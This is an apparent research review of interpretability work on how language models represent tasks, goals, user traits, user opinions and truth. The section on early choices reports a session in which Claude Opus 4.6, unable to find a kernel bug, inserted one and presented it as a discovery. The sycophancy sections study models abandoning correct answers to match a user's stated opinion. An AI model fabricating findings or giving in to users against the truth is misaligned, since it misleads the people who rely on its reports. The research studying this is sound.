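Both methods usually take their vector from the last token before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) also tested other positions in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They gave Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters examples of 14 simple tasks, written as questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:". After one complete example, a linear probe could identify the task at almost any of the formatting tokens. Differences in vocabulary between tasks, such as naming capital cities and giving antonyms, may have helped the probe, but its accuracy stayed high among tasks that share their vocabulary.

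Patching, however, reliably transferred the task only from the colon just before the answer. For most tasks, vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect when the researchers copied them to the same place in a prompt without examples. The task can therefore be decoded through most of the prompt, but the model seems to put it into a usable form only when it is about to answer. Some vectors from other positions did partly work when inserted at that final colon.

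The best layers were again in the middle. Li and colleagues tried only every third layer in the smaller models and every sixth in the largest, so they couldn't locate the best depth more exactly.

Vectors taken after more examples transferred the task better, except on two tasks that required counting colours or fruits in a short list. Even with 32 examples, the patch recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy on these two. The models may need to keep a running count, which one vector at one layer doesn't restore.

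A vector can also encode only part of a task. When a prompt called for different operations on successive words, such as an antonym followed by a translation, the vector at the colon encoded only the first operation. Vectors for later operations formed at the commas between the answers. Inserting only the comma vectors did not fully restore those operations, so the information probably depends on both the colon and the commas.

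These results concern tasks demonstrated by examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the method for extracting function vectors to other kinds of prompt, including instructions. An instruction can also ask for something that never appears in the text, so there may be no answer token, and no position just before it where the task has to become usable.

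### An instruction to think of something else

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. The researchers applied the J-lens in the middle of "crookedly", at the token "ook". "Orange" was the top word over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes ranked highly too. Some intermediate layers showed "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", which relate to the instruction rather than the fruit. In the last few layers, the top token was "edly", which the model was about to write.

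In a second version, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence. At the same token, "arithmetic" and "math" appeared first, then "nine" in deeper layers and "seven" in still deeper ones. The final layers again showed the next token.

The paper gives the order of these readings but not their exact layers, though other measurements on the same model narrow the range. The J-lens shows little before about 38% depth, and the logit lens shows little before about 62%. The logit lens also showed "nine" and "seven" but not "arithmetic" or "math". The name of the task therefore probably appears at around 38–58% depth and the numbers later. In another test, in which the model had to think about citrus fruits while doing the calculation, the answer was visible at 75% depth.

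Much of the effect occurs because the prompt mentions the fruit or the sum. When the prompt merely named a concept or a calculation, the target appeared in the J-lens on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only a little, and telling the model not to think about it left the rate about as high as a bare mention. The rate fell well below that only when the prompt called the concept irrelevant to the task. Finding "orange" in the J-lens is therefore weak evidence that the model is following an instruction to think about oranges. The drop when the prompt called the concept irrelevant is better evidence that instructions control this content.

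A held concept also leaves much of the model's representation of the text unchanged. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" rose in the J-lens by several standard deviations. The reading of a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely changed. Similar instructions about verb tense, part of speech and capital letters had the same effect. Text that actually had the property moved the corresponding probes by three to six standard deviations. The model apparently stores what it has been told to imagine separately from what it has recognised in the text.

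A concept and a calculation were rarely present at the same token. At tokens where one appeared, the other also appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. Two unrelated concepts appeared together about as often as chance would predict. Giving the model both a concept and a calculation impaired the calculation more than the concept. The answer appeared somewhere in the response on 95% of trials when the calculation was the only instruction and on 72% when the model also had to hold a concept.

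All of these results come from reading the model's internal representations. The researchers did not replace "nine" with another number during the copying task to see whether "seven" changed. Their swaps in ordinary arithmetic prompts make such an effect plausible, but the model had to write the result in those prompts.

### Repeat or switch

One experiment on Sonnet 4.5 varied the information that determined the model's choice. The prompt listed a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and then answer with one letter. It chose A after a happy outcome and B after a sad one.

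At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions named both strategies, so the words in the prompt can't alone explain the difference. The readings were medians over layers from 38% to 79% depth, so they place the strategy in the workspace band but don't identify a particular layer. When the researchers replaced each prompt's strategy directions with those from the other, the answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

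The content that the lens found therefore has a causal effect on the model's output, at least in this pair of prompts. However, both histories ended in A, so "switch" always meant B. The inserted directions might have favoured the letter B itself rather than the strategy of switching. A history that ended in B would separate the two explanations, because "switch" should then produce A.

Even if the swap did change the strategy, a strategy is only a means to a goal. The goal in both versions was presumably a happy outcome, and the experiment was not designed to change it.

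### A goal square in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent with an explicit end state. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, received a text map of a maze in which one letter marked the agent's position and another marked the goal. The model had to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, it wrote some reasoning and then chose to move up, down, left or right.

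The model's behaviour matched the stated goal in most respects. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance. But irrelevant objects could distract it. In mazes with a key but no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

To see what the model represents, they took vectors from layers 7, 15 and 23 of its 24 (29%, 63% and 96% depth), at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and the same three just after it. A probe received these vectors with the coordinates of a square and had to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

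At layer 15, before the model began reasoning, a probe with one hidden layer identified up to about 76% of squares correctly, against 39% for a linear probe on mazes of the same size. The probe with the hidden layer often marked several squares around the true position as the goal, but its best guess was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest mazes. Some information about the goal was present at layer 7, but the probe located the goal more precisely at layer 15 than at layer 7 or 23.

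This shows that the goal's location can be decoded, but not that the model represents the square as something to reach. The prompt marks the goal with a letter, so the probe could succeed by reading a record of where that letter is. A better test would mark two squares and instruct the model to reach one of them. If the model's state changed with the instruction while the map stayed the same, it would represent more than the position of a letter.

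Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the decoded one. This may mean the model acts sensibly on an inaccurate map. But some agreement would occur by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open maze. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real map better than the decoded one.

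They also trained a small transformer to predict the agent's next ten moves from the same tokens. It had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. The readings changed with reasoning as follows:

| What the researchers decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Average error of 3.16 steps | Average error of 2.67 steps |
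| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower |

States after reasoning were better for predicting the next one to four moves, while states before reasoning were better for five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representation away from the maze's layout and longer routes, and towards the immediate choice.

The evidence for longer plans is thin. If the figure covers all 300 test runs, 7.3% is about 22 runs. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because real routes seldom double back and often continue in one direction. The map was also easier to decode before reasoning, and a decoder could use it to work out a route that the model had not yet planned. Arghal and colleagues point out that a larger decoder did no better, which counts against this explanation,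 but a larger decoder may have learned less well from 3,000 training runs. They also don't say which layer produced the results for the next moves, including the 66.5%.

Patching did not show that the model uses any of this information at the layers tested. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal to another square so that the correct action changed, then copied internal vectors between the two versions. They tried this on both the map tokens and the formatting tokens where the probes had worked. Patches at layer 7, 15 or 23 changed none of 456 actions.

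Patching all layers at once did change the action, but only at the map tokens or the token just before the answer. Both results were nearly certain in advance, because these patches in effect supply the other map or copy the other answer. The goal's position can thus be decoded at layer 15, but no experiment has shown that the model uses it there. The model may use several layers together, or layers between those tested.

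### Choices that precede the written reasoning

The next move could be decoded with 41.5% accuracy before GPT-OSS-20B wrote any reasoning, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model had already chosen a move. An internal state that records that the goal lies to the right would also help predict a move to the right.

The decoder's 66.5% accuracy after reasoning is surprisingly low, because by then the model has usually settled on a move. Arghal and colleagues note that its probability for the chosen action is close to 1. Much of the information about the move may be in the reasoning text, where the model can attend to it, rather than at the three formatting tokens. A low score at one position is therefore poor evidence that a model is undecided.

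In a simpler test of early choice, Anthropic used seven prompts in which a user told the model to pick something from a given category but keep it secret for now. While the model was still reading the request, the J-lens ranked its eventual answer at or near the top. This usually didn't happen with the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The early ranking might reflect a choice, or it might reflect an association that leads to the same answer every time. Repeating each prompt would help to tell these apart. If the answers varied and the early ranking predicted each one, it would have to reflect more than a fixed favourite.

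Other swaps show that a choice held in the J-space can determine the answer. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 chose soccer. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" made it answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, these swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. The researchers made the swap at every token position, so the result doesn't show when the model made its choice.

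Coding agents can make new choices partway through a long task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a session in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in an operating system's kernel. After failing, it decided to insert a bug itself and present it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word that suggested deception. "Fake" kept appearing while the model went back and forth between inserting the bug and trying again honestly.

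This reading comes from a single selected session, and the model had already begun to change course when the words appeared. To write a false bug, a model needs to represent that the bug is false, whatever its goal, so "fake" may describe the action rather than the goal behind it. Removing the direction for "fake" at that point would show whether the choice depends on it. To identify the goal, researchers would need to find a state that also predicts what the model does in other sessions, including ones where it could satisfy the user without inventing anything.

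## Where are the user's traits and opinions held?

A model's answer can depend on who is asking as well as on the task. A chatbot might recommend different books to a child and a pensioner, even if neither mentions their age, or accept a wrong answer to a chemistry question because the user endorsed it in the prompt. Researchers have traced the path of a stated opinion through the model in some detail. For traits such as age, probes are very accurate and steering has worked, but it is less clear what these results show.

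### Probes for age, gender, education and class

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They could not find real conversations labelled with users' traits, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 artificial ones. The traits were age (four groups), gender (male or female), education (three levels) and socioeconomic status (three levels). In a typical prompt, they asked for a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender.

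They trained two kinds of linear probe. For a reading probe, they added the start of a chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the vector at its last token. For a control probe, they used the vector at the last token of the user's own message, where the model is about to answer. The model may work out the user's age only because it has to complete the added sentence. A reading probe can therefore succeed even if the model does not represent age while it answers, for example, a question about cooking.

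At their best layers, the reading probes were 94–98% accurate and the control probes 91–96%. The reading probes were generally more accurate at deeper layers, which Chen, Wu and colleagues took as a sign that these probes were not simply picking up the raw text.

As a baseline, Garg compared these scores with those of a simple classifier that used no language model. The classifier received counts of single words, word pairs and short letter sequences from the same conversations.

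| Trait | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Every reading probe scores within the wording classifier's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below it. The classifier did about as well when it was given only the user's turns, so the cues are in what the imagined users write. Probe scores improve with depth, but this may simply be because attention has brought more of the conversation's wording to the last token by the deeper layers.

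The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes such characters, rather than cues about the trait itself. When Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status. Training the probes on one model's conversations and testing them on the other's would also be a better test of the probes. A gender probe that still scored 94% would be well above the 76% that the classifier got from wording alone.

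The conversations were written to reveal the trait, so almost any classifier could do well on them. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model has a user model, and Garg does not conclude that it lacks one.

### From stated traits to stereotypes

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) raise a related objection. In the artificial conversations, a user's trait appears mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them, so a probe can't separate the trait from the stereotype. The researchers therefore built 14,000 conversations in which they controlled both the trait and the stereotypes.

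Each conversation opens with an introduction that states a trait of the user, such as being "a 16-year-old", or gives no information. Six requests for advice follow, about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items in these requests are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, as beer is to men. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Reading probes trained on the introductions alone reached 100% accuracy before the second half of the layers in all three models. A search for the phrase "16-year-old" would do as well. The result shows that information about a stated trait reaches the end of the added sentence by the middle of the network. It doesn't show at what depth the model represents a trait it has to infer.

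The same probes are more informative on the rest of the conversation, where Neplenbroek and colleagues averaged their accuracy over the last five layers. When the introduction gave no information and the user then mentioned stereotyped items, the models' internal states shifted towards the stereotyped group, especially for gender and race. The probes were trained only on introductions, so they could not have learned that clothing design is stereotypically female, and that association must come from the language model. A classifier trained on the wording of the same introductions would have had no basis for making that association.

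Some users introduced themselves as members of one group and then asked about items linked to another. All three models made assumptions about gender that contradicted what the user had said. We would expect a user model to produce such errors, but "clothing design" might also push the state towards "woman" in any text, even when someone other than the user likes it. The added sentence asks about "this user", which makes it more likely that the state concerns the user, but it also prompts the model to make a guess it might not otherwise have made.

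Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested how long a stated trait lasts when the later requests are neutral. By the end of the conversation, the probe's accuracy for age had fallen to 67% in OLMo, while Llama's probes stayed above 90% for every trait. Yet after the words "I think the age of this user is", OLMo still assigned the highest probability to the correct age group in about 90% of conversations. The model could therefore still retrieve the user's age, although the probe often failed to read it.

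### Gendered style without an inferred gender

People also reveal something about themselves through how they write. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more common among women, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and expressive adjectives. The other was more direct and used "I". Across four models, requests in the first style tended to produce simpler text, most clearly for emails and job applications. GPT-4's responses to them were also less formal.

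In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a probe on the average of the prompt's vectors distinguished the two styles with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5 of 28 (18% depth). Accuracy was already 96.2% at layer 1 and stayed above 96% through the last layer, so layer 5 was only slightly better than the rest. High accuracy in early layers is expected, because the probe can detect the hedges and pronouns themselves. But the probe did no better than guessing on the input vectors, before the first layer, which is surprising because an average of word vectors should already reflect the extra hedges. The sharp jump at layer 1 may therefore be partly an artefact.

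To test which layers matter, Van Koevering and Field replaced one layer's vectors from the first style with those from the second. They measured how far this moved the predicted next words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original prediction P and the patched prediction Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)], summed over all words w

The divergence was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7 and fell to about 5.4 by layer 22. This is weak evidence about gender, because replacing the prompt's vectors in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the prompt, and because the divergence measures any change in the predicted words, whether or not the answer becomes more formal.

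A further experiment added a gender cue that did not depend on style, an appended instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect on the answers, while the effect of style remained. A probe for the name's gender also peaked at layer 5, but with only 72% accuracy.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. The result for names is evidence against this. If the models wrote simpler emails because they had inferred that the user was a woman, a woman's name should have had some of the same effect. The models could produce both results by responding directly to the style of the request, without representing the user's gender. However, the name is a weak test because the models may need it only for the signature.

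The steering result fits the same explanation. Adding the probe's direction at layer 5 made the model's own writing more hesitant, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths. The direction controls a style that the user and the model can share, not a description of the user.

### What changing a trait does to the answer

Steering experiments avoid the problem of wording, because the user's question stays the same while the researcher changes the trait the model attributes to the user. Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering the model towards opposite groups, such as users with a college education and users with only some schooling. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups, which guessing would get right half the time.

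Steering with directions from the control probes succeeded for 100% of the questions on age and education, 97% on socioeconomic status and 93% on gender. Steering with directions from the reading probes succeeded for 80–93%, depending on the trait, even though the reading probes classified the traits more accurately. Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest that control probes steer better because their training vectors come from many different requests. Those vectors also come from the position where the model prepares its answer, while the reading probes are trained on a position where the model is about to name the trait.

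Chen, Wu and colleagues steered layers 20 to 29 together, out of 40 (50–73% depth), at a strength of 8. They picked this block by trying a few questions outside the test set. The result shows that directions in this part of the network affect the answer, but not which of the ten layers matter or whether other layers would work as well.

Changing the chatbot's assumed user altered the facts it gave as well as its vocabulary. When a user asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

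This is better evidence for a user model than probe accuracy, but conversations with rich and poor users also differ in topic, so a direction that separates them may partly represent luxury and thrift. Adding it could make the chatbot write about budget travel without changing its representation of the user. A test could have a wealthy user ask for advice on behalf of a poor student. If the direction represents the user's status, steering along it should change how the chatbot addresses the user but not the budget it assumes for the student.

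Neplenbroek and colleagues countered the effect of the stereotypes by using the weights of their probes to steer the models' states towards the user's stated identity. These probes had learned from plain statements such as "I am a 16-year-old", which contain few of the topics that go with a trait, so they are less likely to confuse the person with the topic.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for individual neurons in the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. In their prompts, a user mentions something personal, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia fact box about themselves. The researchers wrote the start of the answer up to "gender =", so that the model had to commit itself. They then scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the prediction:

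contribution = activation × (change in the output score per unit of activation)

The second factor was computed on a simplified copy of the model in which the non-linear steps behave as linear ones. One neuron in layer 24 supplied on average 5.2% of the output score when the user seemed male and 1.0% otherwise, and its contribution separated the two groups perfectly. A neuron in layer 18 that responds to references to gender identity and pronouns supplied 10.0% for non-binary users and 1.8% for others. The best neuron for female users, in layer 25, separated the groups less well, with an AUROC of 0.90.

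These three neurons lie at 56–78% depth, which overlaps with the block that Chen, Wu and colleagues steered. The overlap may mean little, because the model had to write a gender as its next word, and a neuron in layer 24 or 25 may help produce the word "Male" rather than represent the user. Arora and colleagues did not test whether changing these neurons changes the answer. In a different task, though, changing a single neuron they found the same way could switch the answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most examples.

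They also found that the model does not store its inferences about the user at a fixed token position. If so, a probe at the last token of the message could miss a trait that the model represents. The best layer for a trait may then depend on the token position as well as the model. So far, the evidence narrows the location of traits only to a broad range of middle and upper-middle layers.

### A stated opinion arrives before the answer

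Opinions are easier to study than traits because a researcher can add one to a prompt, change it or remove it. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sycophantic agreement, in which a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one after the user endorses it. They mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions from the sciences, medicine and engineering.

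They ran each question in three versions. Suppose that the right answer is helium, labelled D, and that hydrogen is labelled B.

| Version | What the prompt contains | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question and its four choices | D, helium |
| Deceptive | The same, plus "I believe the answer is (B)" from the user | B, hydrogen |
| Label-swapped | No opinion, but helium is now labelled B and hydrogen D | B, helium |

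The answer changes from D to B in both the deceptive and the label-swapped versions, but only the deceptive version involves an opinion. Comparing the two separates the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of finding the right letter. All versions end with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the chosen letter.

Questions were kept only if the model answered them correctly both before and after the labels or the texts of the choices were swapped. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions changed the model's answer on 32.8% of these questions, and the experiments use only those.

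For each layer, they copied the vector at the last token from the plain run into one of the other two runs. If D is the plain answer and B the changed one, let Δ be the score of D minus the score of B. The share of the original answer that the patch restores is

restored share = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_plain − Δ_changed)

In an invented example, Δ is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the deceptive run. If patching raises the deceptive run's Δ to 1, it has restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference between the runs.

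In the label-swapped run, patching restored almost nothing up to layer 16, and the restored share then jumped at layer 17 of 32 (53% depth). In the deceptive run, the restored share began to rise around layer 12 (38% depth). At that layer, the vector at the last token contained something that would push the model towards B, although the model had not yet retrieved an answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues call the rise around layer 12 opinion registration and the jump at layer 17 answer retrieval.

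The opinion reaches the last token at layer 12, but the model may first represent it in an earlier layer, since the opinion is present from the start at the words "I believe the answer is (B)". Patching much earlier layers at those words would probably affect the model's answer.

Chen, Ying and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Keyu Wang and colleagues, 2026), as showing that a stated opinion shifts the model's preference between answers in late layers. They found the same pattern when they applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared only the scores of the four answer letters. Each letter had a probability near 25% until layer 16. After that, the probability of the right answer rose sharply in the plain run, and the probability of the user's wrong answer rose sharply in the deceptive run.

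Both results can hold because they concern different events. The logit lens detects a letter only once the state points in the direction that produces that letter as output. From layer 12 to layer 16, the opinion affects the eventual answer in a form that the lens doesn't show. Someone who used only the lens would conclude that the opinion takes effect at layer 17, but before that layer it has already reached the last token and is about to redirect the retrieval.

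The order was the same in the other two models, but the depths differed. Retrieval began at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B-Instruct (56% depth) and at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (67% depth).

### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen, Ying and colleagues then patched the output of one attention head at a time. In layers 17 and above, largely the same heads mattered in the deceptive and label-swapped runs, and their effects had a correlation of 0.85. These heads retrieve an answer whether or not the user has given an opinion. In the earlier layers, the correlation was 0.26, and some heads, which the researchers call opinion heads, had a clear effect only in the deceptive run.

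Probes on the heads' outputs support this division. In the deceptive run, the opinion heads encoded the user's wrong answer strongly and the correct answer only weakly. The retrieval heads encoded whichever answer the model was about to give. Chen, Ying and colleagues cite *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun and colleagues, 2026) for a similar finding that persuasion biases the heads that select an answer.

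In Llama, replacing the outputs of just the four strongest opinion heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, with those from the plain run cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The starting figure is 100% because the researchers had selected questions on which the model gave in. The opinion is spread more widely in Mistral and Gemma, where replacing ten heads left 18.6% and 23.0% of answers sycophantic, respectively.

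Patching requires a second run without the opinion, and that run would not exist in ordinary use, so the researchers also tried ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. Removing a single head in Llama raised accuracy in the deceptive run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it in the plain run by at most 6. The largest gains from one head were 16 points in Mistral and about 18 in Gemma. Ablation also removes whatever else the head does, so a head with a strong effect under patching is not always a good one to remove.

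The heads probably do not produce these effects merely by copying the letter "B" from the user's sentence. In each of three variations on the experiment, eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as in the original. The first variation used trivia questions without choices or letters. The second put the opinion in a later turn, after the model had answered correctly. In the third, the user described the answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

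The opinion heads do not seem to carry the answer itself either. When Chen, Ying and colleagues inserted a retrieval head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely. With an opinion head, the effect was about a fifth as large. They conclude that an opinion head mainly passes on a reference, something like "the answer the user named", which later layers use to look up the answer in the prompt. This would also explain why the logit lens shows nothing between layers 12 and 16, since such a reference is not the name of any answer.

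### Why "Are you sure?" is different

Users can also push a model away from a correct answer without proposing another. Chen, Ying and colleagues tested this by having the user reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew the answer to, and Mistral on 10.7%. Gemma did so on only 0.8%, which left too few cases to analyse.

In Llama, this kind of doubt and a stated opinion involved mostly different heads. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same for both, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two cases was 0.27. Some heads that helped change the answer after "Are you sure?" had the opposite effect when the user named an alternative.

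Several of these heads strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the user expressed doubt. Chen, Ying and colleagues infer that the heads suppress that answer, allowing another to replace it. The patching results support a causal role for the heads, but probing doesn't show whether a head that encodes an answer raises or lowers that answer's score. Measuring each head's direct effect on the correct answer's score would test the inference.

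A detector built on the opinion heads could therefore miss a model that gives in to vague doubt. Sycophancy here has at least two internal causes, so there may be no single best layer or set of heads for it.

### Whose opinion is it?

The experiments with opinion heads don't show that a model keeps track of who holds an opinion, which it must do to represent the opinion as the user's. Chen, Ying and colleagues also studied the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before Meta trained it as a chatbot. Because "I" and "you" have no fixed meaning for such a model, they replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)." Early heads still carried the wrong answer's influence, and seven of the ten strongest were the same in the chatbot version when it received the same statement.

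Nobody in that prompt holds the opinion, so the heads may respond to any answer suggested in the text, including the user's opinion. Chatbot training seems to strengthen this response. The ten strongest early heads in the chatbot had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The retrieval heads hardly changed. A prompt in which the user reports a friend's opinion and rejects it would show whether the heads distinguish between the two people.

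Stories provide a clearer test of whether a model can keep different people's beliefs apart, because two characters may believe different things and neither may know the truth. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each change the contents of a container, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. Their patching experiments indicate that the model tags characters, objects and contents by order of appearance. To answer, it uses the tags for the character and the object to find the matching contents, and only then retrieves the word for them. If the story says that one character can see what the other does, another tag links the two, so that the observer's belief includes what they saw.

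A user's opinion follows a similar path, in which a reference also reaches the last token before the model retrieves the answer. But looking something up by reference is useful for many tasks, so this similarity does not show that the same heads do both. The two studies also used models of very different sizes. Researchers could test for shared heads directly by removing the opinion heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asking it about a character with a false belief. If the model could no longer report that belief, the two abilities would share components. If it still could, removing these heads would reduce sycophancy without harming the model's ability to represent other people's mistakes.

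## Where do truth and the decision to lie appear?

A user's false opinion can lead a model to give a false answer, and so can an instruction to lie. In an example from *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether "Antananarivo is a name of a country" is true. The model normally answers "False", but it answers "True" when the prompt tells it to lie. The statement is false, since Antananarivo is the capital of Madagascar, but a model that had learned the wrong fact could represent it as true. Knowing how a model represents the statement also isn't enough to tell whether its answer will contradict that representation, because the same representation can precede either answer.

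Researchers usually train probes on statements labeled true or false. These labels match what the model represents only for facts it has learned, so most studies use easy statements. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, instead asks a model several related questions and counts an answer as a belief only if the model's answers are consistent. Larger models pass this check more often, though the paper notes that people still dispute whether language models have beliefs.

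### From a truth classifier to a truth direction

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. For each of five layers of OPT-6.7b, which has 32, they trained a small neural network to tell true sentences from false ones using that layer's vectors. Each time, they trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so the classifier could not succeed just by learning facts about one topic. Layer 20 (63% depth) gave the best average accuracy, 71%. Layer 16 and the last layer reached about 65%, and a classifier trained on BERT's sentence vectors reached 54%. None of the five layers was in the first half of the model, so the study could not have found an earlier peak.

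Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that such classifiers fail on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded with simpler statements and with patching. One of their prompts contains two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran LLaMA-2-13B on this prompt and on a version with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They then copied single vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far the answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE".

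Vectors in three places affected the answer. Those at the city's name probably represent the city. Those at the end of the prompt already encode the answer, since the unembedding turns them directly into words like "true". The third group lies between these, at the statement's last word and its full stop, and affected the answer up to layer 15 of 40 (38% depth). Marks and Tegmark proposed that these vectors represent whether the statement is true.

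Marks and Tegmark also found truth directions. By changing the model's state along them, they made it treat false statements as true and true statements as false. A record of "Toronto" at the full stop, which later layers compare with "Canada", could explain the result of the patch alone, but a record of one city could not have this effect on statements about other cities.

The truth direction also changes with depth. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the one that separates true from false negated versions. The two directions are roughly at right angles around layer 12 and align in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that some layers may represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China. A probe for association would classify plain statements well but misclassify "Beijing is not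 in China".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, account for the failures on negation with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

h ≈ average + τ · t_G + τ · p · t_P

*Truth is Universal* reports two truth-related directions in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the effect of t_P reverses with negation. True and false plain statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two vectors is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so the angle between them is obtuse when t_P is longer, right when the lengths are equal, and acute when t_G is longer. The change that Marks and Tegmark saw would mean that t_G grows relative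 to t_P as the model processes the statement. A probe can therefore be very accurate on plain statements at a layer where t_G is still weak.

### What the wording leaves unexplained

Garg tested how accurately a classifier could label Marks and Tegmark's statements as true or false using only short sequences of letters and words. Its accuracy was near chance on most single datasets, but reached 97–99% on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because the wording of the numbers is enough to predict the answer. A probe trained and tested on those comparisons therefore shows little about the model.

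Transfer between datasets is much better evidence. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 49% on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 97%. When trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the text classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96–99%. On Garg's measure, the probes recovered up to 98% of the headroom.

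The second transfer is also evidence against close association. In negated sentences, the more probable wording is usually false, as in "The city of Paris is not in France". For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of −0.89 between the truth of negated statements about translations and the probability the model assigns to their text. A probe that had learned to recognise probable text would have done far worse than chance on these statements.

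### The depth at which truth is easiest to read

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared all layers by the ratio of between-class to within-class variance, which is the distance between the average true and average false vectors relative to the spread within each group. The ratio peaked at layer 12 of 32 (38% depth) in Llama-3.1-8B, and they selected layer 33 of 80 (41%) in Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-2-7B had a peak only for translations and little separation on other topics.

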